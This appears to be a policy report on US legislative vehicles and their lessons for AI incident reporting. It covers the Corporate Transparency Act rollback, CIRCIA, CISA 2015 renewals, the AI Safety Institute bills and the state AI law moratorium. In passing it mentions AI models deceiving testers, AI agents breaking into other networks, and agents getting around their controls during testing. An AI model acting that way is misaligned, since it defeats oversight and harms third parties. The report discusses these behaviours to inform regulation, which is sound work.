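Lobbying may also have played a part. After a comedian complained about the law on X, Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting effort, said he could "look into it". A day later, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the law. CBS News asked the department whether Musk had contacted it about the rule and got no answer, so the timing is suggestive at most.

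FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that kept the exemption, and the rule took effect three days later. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) called the change permanent. GAO, which audits for Congress, concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the law required a 60-day wait before the rule took effect, and that FinCEN's reason for skipping it was not valid. This fault in timing does not affect the substance of the exemption.

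### The position in late 2026

American companies have no duty to report, but on 27 October 2026 twenty states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury in federal court in Oregon over the rules that exempt them. The plaintiffs claim that the rules cut the number of companies covered from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, and that the foreign companies still covered can easily avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

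According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, the states mainly argue that Congress did not authorize FinCEN to exempt every domestic company, and that FinCEN did not properly explain why it had abandoned its earlier findings. The first argument raises a real question. The exemption clause covers "any class of entities", which is very broad wording, but it is odd to read an exemption clause as permission to cancel nearly the whole law. The second argument may be easier to win, but winning it would achieve less, since the Treasury could issue the same exemption again with better reasons.

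The states also want to stop FinCEN from deleting what it has collected. American companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons*, FinCEN plans a one-time deletion of information that it received before 11 February 2027 and reasonably believes came from Americans. The county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, sued in November and also want a judge to block the deletion. On 30 November a bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general objected to it in a letter to the National Archives, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction* (2026). A future administration could restore the duty by issuing a new rule, but if the deletion goes ahead, millions of companies would have to file again.

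Congress could settle the dispute. In January 2025, Republicans reintroduced a bill to repeal the act, but in August 2026 Grassley and Whitehouse said that the final rule "undermines the clear intent of the law". Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) says an amendment is unlikely before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Why enactment did not secure enforcement

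The act survived a veto and a constitutional challenge in an appeals court, but the Treasury removed most of its effect in a few weeks. The exemption clause made this easier. A sponsor worried about a hostile administration could write a narrower one, for example by letting an agency exempt individual companies but not whole classes. That would help against a formal exemption, but it would not have stopped the Treasury from announcing on 2 March 2025, before it had written any rule, that it would not impose fines.

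Enforcement of Section 889 depends less on the administration's policy, because whistleblowers can sue under the False Claims Act over a false declaration. The Corporate Transparency Act gave nobody outside the federal government a comparable power over companies that failed to file. A law on AI developers could let state attorneys general enforce its requirements, though that would probably make the law harder to pass.

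The long delay before the main deadline also mattered, because the new administration inherited a duty that most companies had not yet met and that the courts had suspended. If companies had filed by 2023, investigators would have had time to use the register and perhaps to defend it by citing cases it had helped solve.

### How far the case applies to AI developers

The Corporate Transparency Act covered nearly 33 million companies, while a law on frontier developers might cover a few dozen at most. Frontier developers would probably have been exempt from the 2021 act as large companies. The main complaint against that act was the burden on small firms, which would not be a convincing objection from a business that spends billions of dollars on computing. But a handful of rich companies can organise more easily than millions of small ones, and each can afford to contest every clause. The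 politics of a frontier developer law could therefore be harder or easier, and this case doesn't help much in predicting which.

An AI reporting duty would be easier to administer because it would cover so few companies. FinCEN had to reach millions of owners, many of whom had probably never heard of it, and it received fewer than half as many reports as there were companies covered. An AI regulator could contact every covered developer individually and would notice at once if one failed to report.

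A bigger difference is the kind of information reported. An ownership report is a short list of facts that a company usually knows already. An AI incident report requires someone to judge whether a model's behaviour was serious enough to count, and the details may include trade secrets or help an attacker. FinCEN took 21 months to publish its rule, and a rule on AI incidents could easily take longer. The cyber incident reporting law, which Congress enacted in a spending bill, is a closer comparison on this point.

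Incident reports also lose their value faster than ownership reports. A company's ownership may stay the same for years, so a late filing can still help an investigator. A report that an AI system has broken into another company's network is most useful within hours or days, while others can still protect themselves. If an administration stopped enforcing an AI reporting duty for even a few months, it could therefore do harm that later enforcement would not repair.

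## Cyber incident reporting: dropped from a defence bill, enacted in a spending bill

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the closest American precedent for mandatory AI incident reports. It requires companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy, banking and communications, to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours. Negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2021, and Congress enacted it in a spending bill three months later. As of November 2026, no company had been required to file a report under it, because the duty starts only when the government finishes a rule that is more than a year late.

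The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. "CISA 2015" refers instead to an older law on sharing information about cyber threats, which has had its own trouble with legislative vehicles.

### The attacks behind the law

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. It soon traced the intrusion to an infected update of SolarWinds software. The same hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had also broken into the networks of several federal agencies. The government learned of this largely because FireEye chose to disclose its own breach.

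IBM's *CISA releases landmark cyber incident reporting proposal* names two more attacks that inspired the law, one on Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the other on Colonial Pipeline. The Colonial Pipeline attack, a ransomware attack in May 2021, shut down a main fuel supply line to the East Coast for several days, and the company paid the criminals about $4.4 million.

More than three dozen federal reporting requirements already applied to particular industries or kinds of data, and every state had a data breach law, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule for the act. But none of them covered critical infrastructure as a whole. A Senate committee complained in a fact sheet that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on that infrastructure.

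### How it missed the defence bill

The House included a reporting requirement, sponsored by Representative Yvette Clarke, in the FY2022 NDAA that it passed in September 2021. In the Senate, Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, wanted reports within 24 hours and daily fines based on a company's revenue, while Gary Peters and Rob Portman, the leaders of the Homeland Security committee, preferred 72 hours. By November these senators had agreed on a joint amendment that gave companies 72 hours to report incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments.

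Senator Rick Scott wanted to limit the duty to critical infrastructure and objected that the amendment would also make many other businesses report ransom payments. The Senate never voted on the amendment, because a wider dispute over amendments stopped it from finishing its own defence bill that year. House and Senate negotiators published their compromise text on 7 December without any reporting requirement.

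Clarke and Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, blamed Senate Republican leaders. They said the disagreement had lasted until that morning, when it was too late to change the defence bill. They had an interest in blaming the other party, but later events support the claim that the two sides were close. The Senate passed a cybersecurity package containing the reporting requirement by unanimous consent on 1 March 2022.

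The proposal appears to have been delayed rather than crowded out. It had powerful sponsors in both chambers, but was dropped from the defence bill because of a dispute about its own content, which its supporters settled slightly too late.

### Three months later, a spending bill

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, members of Congress feared that Russian hackers would attack American infrastructure. Congressional leaders moved the reporting requirement from the Senate's package to that year's overdue spending bill. The Justice Department complained that reports would go to CISA and not directly to the FBI, but Congress kept the arrangement. President Biden signed the spending bill on 15 March. In December 2022 Congress amended CIRCIA through the FY2023 NDAA, having left the requirement out of the previous year's NDAA.

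Missing the defence bill therefore delayed CIRCIA by only about three months, but a sponsor shouldn't count on such luck. By March 2022, CIRCIA had an agreed text, no senator was willing to block it, and government funding was about to run out during a war scare. If an AI proposal is dropped over a real disagreement about who should report, someone would need to settle that disagreement before a second vehicle could help.

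The changes partly diluted the proposal. The final law dropped Warner's fines and requires reports of ransom payments only from companies that must also report incidents. Narrowing the ransom rule was defensible, since a law about critical infrastructure has little need for reports from every medium-sized business that pays a ransom.

### How the reporting duty works

The law applies to "covered entities", which CISA must define within the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. A covered entity must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. This period can start before the company finishes investigating, but not before it notices the attack. The company must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying, and send a supplement if it later learns something substantially new.

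Companies must also keep the related data and records for at least two years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Proposed Regulation on Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). This lets investigators work out how an attack happened even if the first report gave little detail.

Congress tried to make it safe for companies to report honestly. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and the public can't obtain the report through a freedom of information request. The law also restricts how the government may use it. In particular, a regulator generally can't use information it has only from the report to punish the company for the breach.

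If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. Companies have some reason to cooperate early, because the legal protections cover an answer to the first request, but CISA may pass what it obtains through a subpoena to prosecutors or regulators. CISA can also start the process of suspending or barring a company from government contracts, and deliberately lying in a report can be a crime.

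But the law sets no fine for simply failing to report. A company that keeps quiet risks little unless CISA hears about the attack from someone else. Relying on other sources may work tolerably well for ransomware, which often disrupts services that customers notice. It would work much less well for an AI developer that finds alarming behaviour in a model only its own staff can use.

### What Congress left to CISA

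Paul, Weiss (2024), a law firm, points out that Congress left CISA to define precisely who must report and what they must tell it.

| Question | What Congress settled | What it left to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Companies in a critical infrastructure sector, with factors for CISA to consider | Which of those companies |
| What do they report? | "Substantial" cyber incidents, and ransom payments after ransomware attacks | What makes an incident substantial, and what a report must contain |
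| How quickly? | 72 hours and 24 hours | How to calculate the deadlines |
| What if they don't? | Requests, subpoenas, court enforcement | The detailed procedures |
| When does the duty start? | Deadlines for publishing the rule | The starting date |

Leaving the definitions open probably helped the bill pass. The hardest argument in 2021 was about scope, and members who worried about small companies could vote for a law that didn't yet specify which companies it covered. Trade associations could support the bill and argue about coverage later. Leaving the definitions to CISA also made some technical sense, because the agency knows more than Congress about which pipeline operators matter and which intrusions are serious.

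The last row matters most for timing. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* confirms that the reporting requirements take effect only after the rulemaking, whereas the Huawei ban had fixed starting dates. Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until CISA finishes the rule, so those that dislike it benefit from every delay. A sponsor of AI incident reporting could avoid this by writing a basic definition into the statute that applies on a fixed date if the agency has not finished a better one.

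### A rule that missed its deadlines

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 months after publication to finish it. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late, so the final rule was due in early October 2025.

The proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 entities, about 1% of the number of companies that originally had to report their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. CISA expected the covered entities to file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It estimated that the proposal would cost $2.6 billion over those eleven years, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the federal government.

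The industry figure works out at roughly $4,400 per company. The largest cost is for reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records, while writing reports accounts for less than half of the total. This is a reason to define carefully which companies the law covers, because a company that never suffers a serious attack still pays to find out whether the law applies to it. The estimate for the government is also a warning to anyone designing an AI reporting system, because a regulator needs people and computers to make use of the reports it receives.

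Companies complained that the proposal was too broad and duplicated other requirements. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, another law firm's note, criticised it for greatly expanding reporting without aligning the new duty with existing federal ones. The proposal would let a company skip the CIRCIA report if it gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and CISA has an agreement with that agency. CIRCIA does not override any of the older requirements. Some members of Congress also thought the proposal too broad, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, although Congress had avoided that argument when it wrote the statute.

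CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and then later targets of May and September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Before finishing the rule, it held town halls to hear more about "refining the scope and burden" of the requirements (CISA's announcement, quoted in PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*). A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security also disrupted the schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

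On 1 October 2026 CISA sent its final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. A few days earlier, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), told clients that such reviews had often taken only a few weeks and that anyone who still wanted changes should request a meeting quickly. The draft was not public, so companies had to lobby for changes without having read it.

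Records showed the rule still under review on 11 November, two days after CISA updated its voluntary reporting form, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

Most of this delay was intended, since Congress allowed about three and a half years for the rule. The overrun of more than a year has several possible causes, including the shutdown, a change of administration and cuts to CISA's staff. But the disputes CISA has had to resolve are mostly about definitions that Congress left to the agency. A statute with a narrower and more exact list of companies would probably have produced a rule sooner, though it might not have passed.

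### The older law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they voluntarily share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It took the same route into law as CIRCIA later did. In June 2015 Senate leaders tried to attach it to the defence bill but got 56 votes, four short of the 60 they needed. That December Congress enacted it as part of a spending law.

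Congress set the act to expire on 30 September 2025. Renewal had wide support, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill to extend the law to 2035. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, has held up renewal. He demands an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove lawful speech, an issue that has little to do with sharing threat data. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the 2015 law with the agency that has the same initials. Paul is angry at the agency over its contacts with social media platforms under Biden.

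The law expired on schedule, just as a government shutdown began. The funding law of 12 November 2025 revived it for a few weeks, but negotiators then left a long renewal out of the FY2026 NDAA. The law lapsed again in early 2026 before Congress extended it to 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes the next short extension, to 11 December 2026, in the continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September.

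As a committee chair, Paul has been able to block a ten-year renewal but not the short extensions, which party leaders attach as riders to funding bills that few senators will oppose. The Senate passed the September measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

The practical damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty had probably discouraged new organisations from joining in. The risk may be greater for newer schemes. Industry groups warned in July 2026 that Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix software weaknesses exposed by AI, depends on the law's protections.

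The House version of the FY2027 NDAA would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked negotiators to keep the provision. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a bill that might carry both temporary funding and the NDAA. That bill could include a long renewal or another short one. If neither passes by 11 December, the law will lapse for a third time. Even if this attempt fails, a long renewal should be easier from January, because Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate.

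Sponsors of AI laws often accept a sunset clause to win over doubters, reasonably arguing that the technology will change. But when the 2015 law reached its sunset after ten years, a single chairman could hold up a popular programme to get something else, and Congress spent its time extending the law instead of updating it. Daniel, for example, wants a renewed law to mention "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A sunset is also more dangerous for a reporting mandate than for a voluntary scheme, because companies that dislike the mandate can wait for it to expire.

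### Would a theft of model weights count?

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Congress passed CIRCIA before ChatGPT existed, so whether the law covers such a theft depends on definitions written for other purposes.

The law does not currently require a report because the rule isn't in force. The developer could tell CISA voluntarily. Other duties might apply, such as the 72-hour reporting rule for defence contractors if the attack reached protected military information. A publicly listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

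The 2024 proposal would probably cover a large commercial AI developer. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the proposal generally covers any company in a sector that is too big to count as a small business. A laboratory that trains models but sells nothing might argue that it is outside the sector. That argument is not absurd, because the sector descriptions that CISA relies on are mostly about a decade old and were not written to define who should be regulated.

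The theft seems to fit the definition of an incident. The proposal covers an event that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on a computer system without lawful authority, provided that the loss is substantial. The loss of a developer's most valuable secret would seem substantial, even if the developer's services kept running normally. An employee who copied the weights without permission could well trigger the duty too. Distillation is much more doubtful, because the copier may only have used the product as a paying customer and never entered the developer's systems.

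All of this could change in the final rule, because CISA has been under pressure to narrow the lists of covered companies and reportable incidents.

Even a broad final rule would leave out most of what people mean by an AI incident, because CIRCIA is about attacks on a company's computers. A model can deceive its testers or give someone useful help with a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a computer. If a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's network, the victim may have to report the intrusion, but the developer may not, because its own systems are intact. The Pentagon's proposed AI incident programme would collect reports about the military's own systems. Only a measure such as the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers generally to report incidents.

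## The AI Safety Institute and the year-end bills of 2024

The defence act that contained the Corporate Transparency Act also contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which gave federal agencies, but not AI companies, new duties on AI. Four years later, supporters of the AI Safety Institute, a government office that tests advanced AI models, wanted Congress to establish it in law before the end of 2024. The FY2025 NDAA did not do so. Later that December, a spending bill containing many other technology measures collapsed within days of its publication.

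### The AI division of the FY2021 defence act

The initiative act is Division E of the FY2021 NDAA. Much of it came from bills introduced separately in the same Congress, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2021) noted. Congress created a National AI Initiative to coordinate federal work on AI, with an office led by the White House and an advisory committee of outside experts. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to develop a framework for managing AI risks.

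NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023. The defence act authorised $400 million for NIST through FY2025, but the money had to come from spending bills. In *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, the law firm Wiley called the act "a massive step forward" for AI policy well beyond defence.

These provisions fitted into a defence bill fairly easily. The committees that oversee NIST only had to agree to give their own agency more work, and AI companies had little reason to object to guidance they could help write. But an agency can neglect a duty over time even when it is in a statute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the advisory committee had not met in public since President Trump returned to office thirteen months earlier.

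### Two bills for one institute

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023 without an act of Congress. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. A later administration could close the institute or change its purpose without asking Congress, so its supporters wanted to "codify" it, meaning write it into statute.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, were the lead sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in April 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, pulled it from a session planned for May, according to DLA Piper (2024). The committee approved it by voice vote on 31 July, leaving little time before the November election. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a report by the law firm Mintz, described the bills approved that day as unlikely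 to pass unless Congress attached them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. The House Science Committee approved its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, on 11 September.

Neither bill would have imposed requirements on AI developers. The Senate bill would have had the institute write voluntary standards and set up testbeds for AI models with the national laboratories. The House bill would have created a centre at NIST to study and evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, and authorized $10 million for it. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill. Supporters of the House bill included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

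In October, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities signed a letter asking Congress to act before the end of the year. They argued that the United States would otherwise "risk letting other countries write the rules" (ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The coalition was unusually broad, because the letter's organisers were ITI, a trade association for technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The companies also had a practical interest, since a developer that volunteers its models for testing wants to know that the testing office will still exist the next year.

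Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was the clearest opponent. He got several amendments into the Senate bill, including one against what he saw as political guidance on AI ethics. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that this amendment would make the president forbid agencies from saying, for example, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The amendment was unrelated to testing models for dangerous abilities, but it gave Democrats a reason to dislike a bill they were sponsoring.

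The two chambers also had to reconcile their texts, which committee staff described to FedScoop as "fairly different". Some of the differences were trivial and easy to fix. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, pointed out in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) that the Senate bill required "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director. Presumably it meant the head of NIST, but another part of the bill used the same word for the head of the National Science Foundation. Staff would have needed longer to agree on what the institute should do and what to keep from Cruz's amendments.

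### Missing the defence bill

The compromise text of the FY2025 NDAA, which House and Senate negotiators published on 7 December 2024, left out the institute. It is not certain why, but the institute's supporters were clearly running late. According to The Lobby News' bill tracker *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the Commerce Committee did not formally send its bill to the full Senate until 18 December, the day the Senate gave the defence bill final approval. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill the same day, more than three months after the committee's request.

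A provision can get into a defence bill without completing these steps, but it is hard to add one without committee clearance. Staff normally seek the agreement of the "Four Corners", and Cruz was one of them and about to become chairman. Trump had just won an election after promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so Republicans who disliked parts of the institute's work could expect better terms if they waited a few weeks.

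The institute therefore probably failed because there was no agreement on it, rather than because something else crowded it out. It had endorsements from 60 organisations, but it needed the consent of a few people on two committees.

### Three spending bills in four days

Government funding was due to run out at the end of 20 December. On 17 December, leaders of both parties published a continuing resolution to extend it until 14 March. The bill ran to more than 1,500 pages because it was the "last major vehicle in this Congress", as Axios (2024) put it. Its technology provisions included:

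- the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones
- the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which limits American investment in Chinese technology
- measures to secure the supply of computer chips and keep Chinese equipment out of telecommunications networks
- a renewal of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the government's use of radio frequencies
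- House measures on the export of AI technology
- bills on rural broadband and on foreign ownership of communications companies

Axios did not list the AI Safety Institute among the bill's technology measures when the bill came out. The institute had apparently been dropped before the bill collapsed, so the collapse was not what ended its chances.

Elon Musk, then a close adviser to President-elect Trump, attacked the bill in dozens of posts on 18 December. He told his followers to "Kill the Bill" and said any member who voted for it deserved to lose their seat. Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance then opposed it and called for a "streamlined" bill without concessions to Democrats. Trump also wanted Congress to deal with the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, before he took office.

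| Text | Length | Technology riders | Debt limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December | More than 1,500 pages | Included | Unchanged | Leaders abandoned it before a vote |
| 19 December | Just over 100 pages | Dropped | Suspended until early 2027 | The House voted it down that day |
| 20 December | 118 pages | Dropped | Unchanged | The House passed it that day, the Senate passed it 85 to 11, and Biden signed it on 21 December |

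Stein, Romm and Gilbert (2024) reported that the first two versions would have cost the government roughly the same. The second, shorter version kept $100.4 billion of disaster aid and $5.7 billion for submarines, and dropped mostly policy provisions.

Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, suspected a more specific motive. In a letter reported by Communications Daily (2024), she noted that the investment limits could have affected Musk, whose company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. In the same cut, leaders also removed new rules on drug pricing, a pay raise for members of Congress and the transfer of a football stadium to the city of Washington. They seem to have dropped almost everything not needed to fund the government or win over particular members.

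The technology riders were clearly crowded out by other disputes. Party leaders had already accepted them, and the fight that removed them was about the length of the bill, its concessions to Democrats and the debt limit. The provision on removing deepfake pornography was dropped with hardly anyone having to argue against it. Since packages of this kind nearly always pass, a sponsor might reasonably have thought the hard part was over once the text was released.

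The Corporate Transparency Act had been safer as part of the defence bill four years earlier. Trump vetoed that bill after both chambers had passed it, so members could override him without reopening the text. In 2024 he did not yet have a veto, but he and Musk intervened before the vote, when leaders could still replace 1,500 pages with 100. In those few days, a rider can be dropped even if nobody objects to it. Because the Congress was about to end, sponsors whose riders were dropped had to reintroduce their bills in January.

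### The Take It Down Act passes alone

The Take It Down Act became law only five months later. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against platforms that don't comply.

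The Senate had already passed the bill on its own in early December 2024, so it needed only a House vote when the spending bill collapsed. Cruz, its lead sponsor, reintroduced it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Platforms had another year, until May 2026, to set up the removal process it required.

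The act suggests that technology mandates can pass without being part of larger bills. It puts a binding duty on private companies, with a short deadline and a federal enforcer. Congress passed it even though civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe.

It also had advantages that a law on frontier developers would be unlikely to have. Its supporters could point to identifiable victims, many of them teenagers. The first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it, and several large platforms supported it. As committee chairman in 2025, Cruz could move his own bill quickly, whereas the AI Safety Institute bill had needed his consent and he wanted to change it.

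### The investment limits wait for another defence bill

The investment limits had a longer history of nearly passing. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a milder version to its FY2024 defence bill. This version would have required investors to notify the Treasury about certain deals in Chinese technology, but negotiators dropped it. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules for whole sectors, and his committee had a claim to jurisdiction over the subject.

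By December 2024 the two sides had found a compromise. Their text in the first spending bill would have let the president impose sanctions (EY, 2024) and would have restricted investment in sensitive technologies. After that bill collapsed, the sponsors waited a year for another vehicle. Congress enacted a revised version of the text in the FY2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

The year's delay did less harm than it might have, because the Treasury already had a similar programme under an order that Biden issued in 2023. Since January 2025 that programme has banned some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, and required investors to report others. The new law gives the programme a basis in statute and extends it to more countries and technologies. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules, so the law will take full effect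 more than two years after the first spending bill.

Like the Corporate Transparency Act, the investment law binds private firms, including those without government contracts. The proposal moved from one legislative vehicle to the next because negotiators had already worked out a compromise and it had support in both parties. At the start of 2025, there were two different bills for the AI Safety Institute, and a new chairman in the Senate was sceptical.

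### An institute still without a statute

The Trump administration kept the institute, though its defenders had feared worse, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In January 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the House effort to codify it, said it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency of this kind. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that codifying the centre was important. The Republican objection that the 2024 bills had faced had largely gone.

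Cantwell, Young and two colleagues reintroduced their Senate bill in February 2026. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Obernolte offered an amendment to restore the $100 million a year proposed in his earlier draft, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

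Despite agreement in principle, the House has not voted on Obernolte's bill. It is one of eleven he created by splitting up a large draft, because the draft might otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. None of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

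The administration has renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The pending bills use older or different names.

The lack of a statute has more serious effects than the changing name. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that the centre had no permanent leader. The centre had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this would let the White House alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes, though others think it could bring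 the centre more attention and money. Members of Congress had already asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing some of its safety reports.

A statute could settle some of this by specifying whom the centre reports to and requiring it to publish its results, but it would not guarantee funding. H.R. 8516, another House bill, would add the centre to Division E of the FY2021 defence act, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress has funded the centre without establishing it in statute, providing $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

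The centre still works within those limits. In October it joined the National Security Agency and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One is to notify the government. The FRONTIER Act would give the centre a role in a mandatory system.

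As of early December 2026, no statute yet establishes the centre. If Congress does not pass one before its term ends in January, the current bills will lapse, as those of 2024 did.

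## The 2025 budget bill and the proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, usually called the moratorium, into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that was President Trump's main legislative priority. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. The Senate rewrote the moratorium several times, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

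Republicans put the ban in a reconciliation bill, which they could pass with their 53 Senate seats alone. An ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had little reason to override state laws without getting a federal rule in return. However, the Byrd rule limited what the reconciliation bill could contain.

### The House text

The moratorium was part of a section on government computers. The section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its systems with commercial AI, and barred every state and local government from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The full text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include statistical models that produce a score or a recommendation, which could cover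 the formula an insurer uses to set prices.

The ban's exemptions were narrow. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt. They could also enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties, an exemption the House added shortly before the vote, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another exemption seemed meant for ordinary laws that treat AI like any other technology, but because the drafters joined its conditions with "and", read literally it covered only those whose main purpose was to promote AI. A state law that required developers to report incidents would have been unenforceable for ten years unless breaking it was a crime.

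The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. Members voted on the whole package and had no separate floor vote on the moratorium.

### A patchwork of laws, or no law at all

Business groups mostly argued that companies could not cope with different rules in every state. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork", and the National Retail Federation also supported a moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, said that the federal government should set the rules for interstate commerce (Jackson, 2025, *‘Big Beautiful’ Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a single standard was necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries", presumably meaning China above all.

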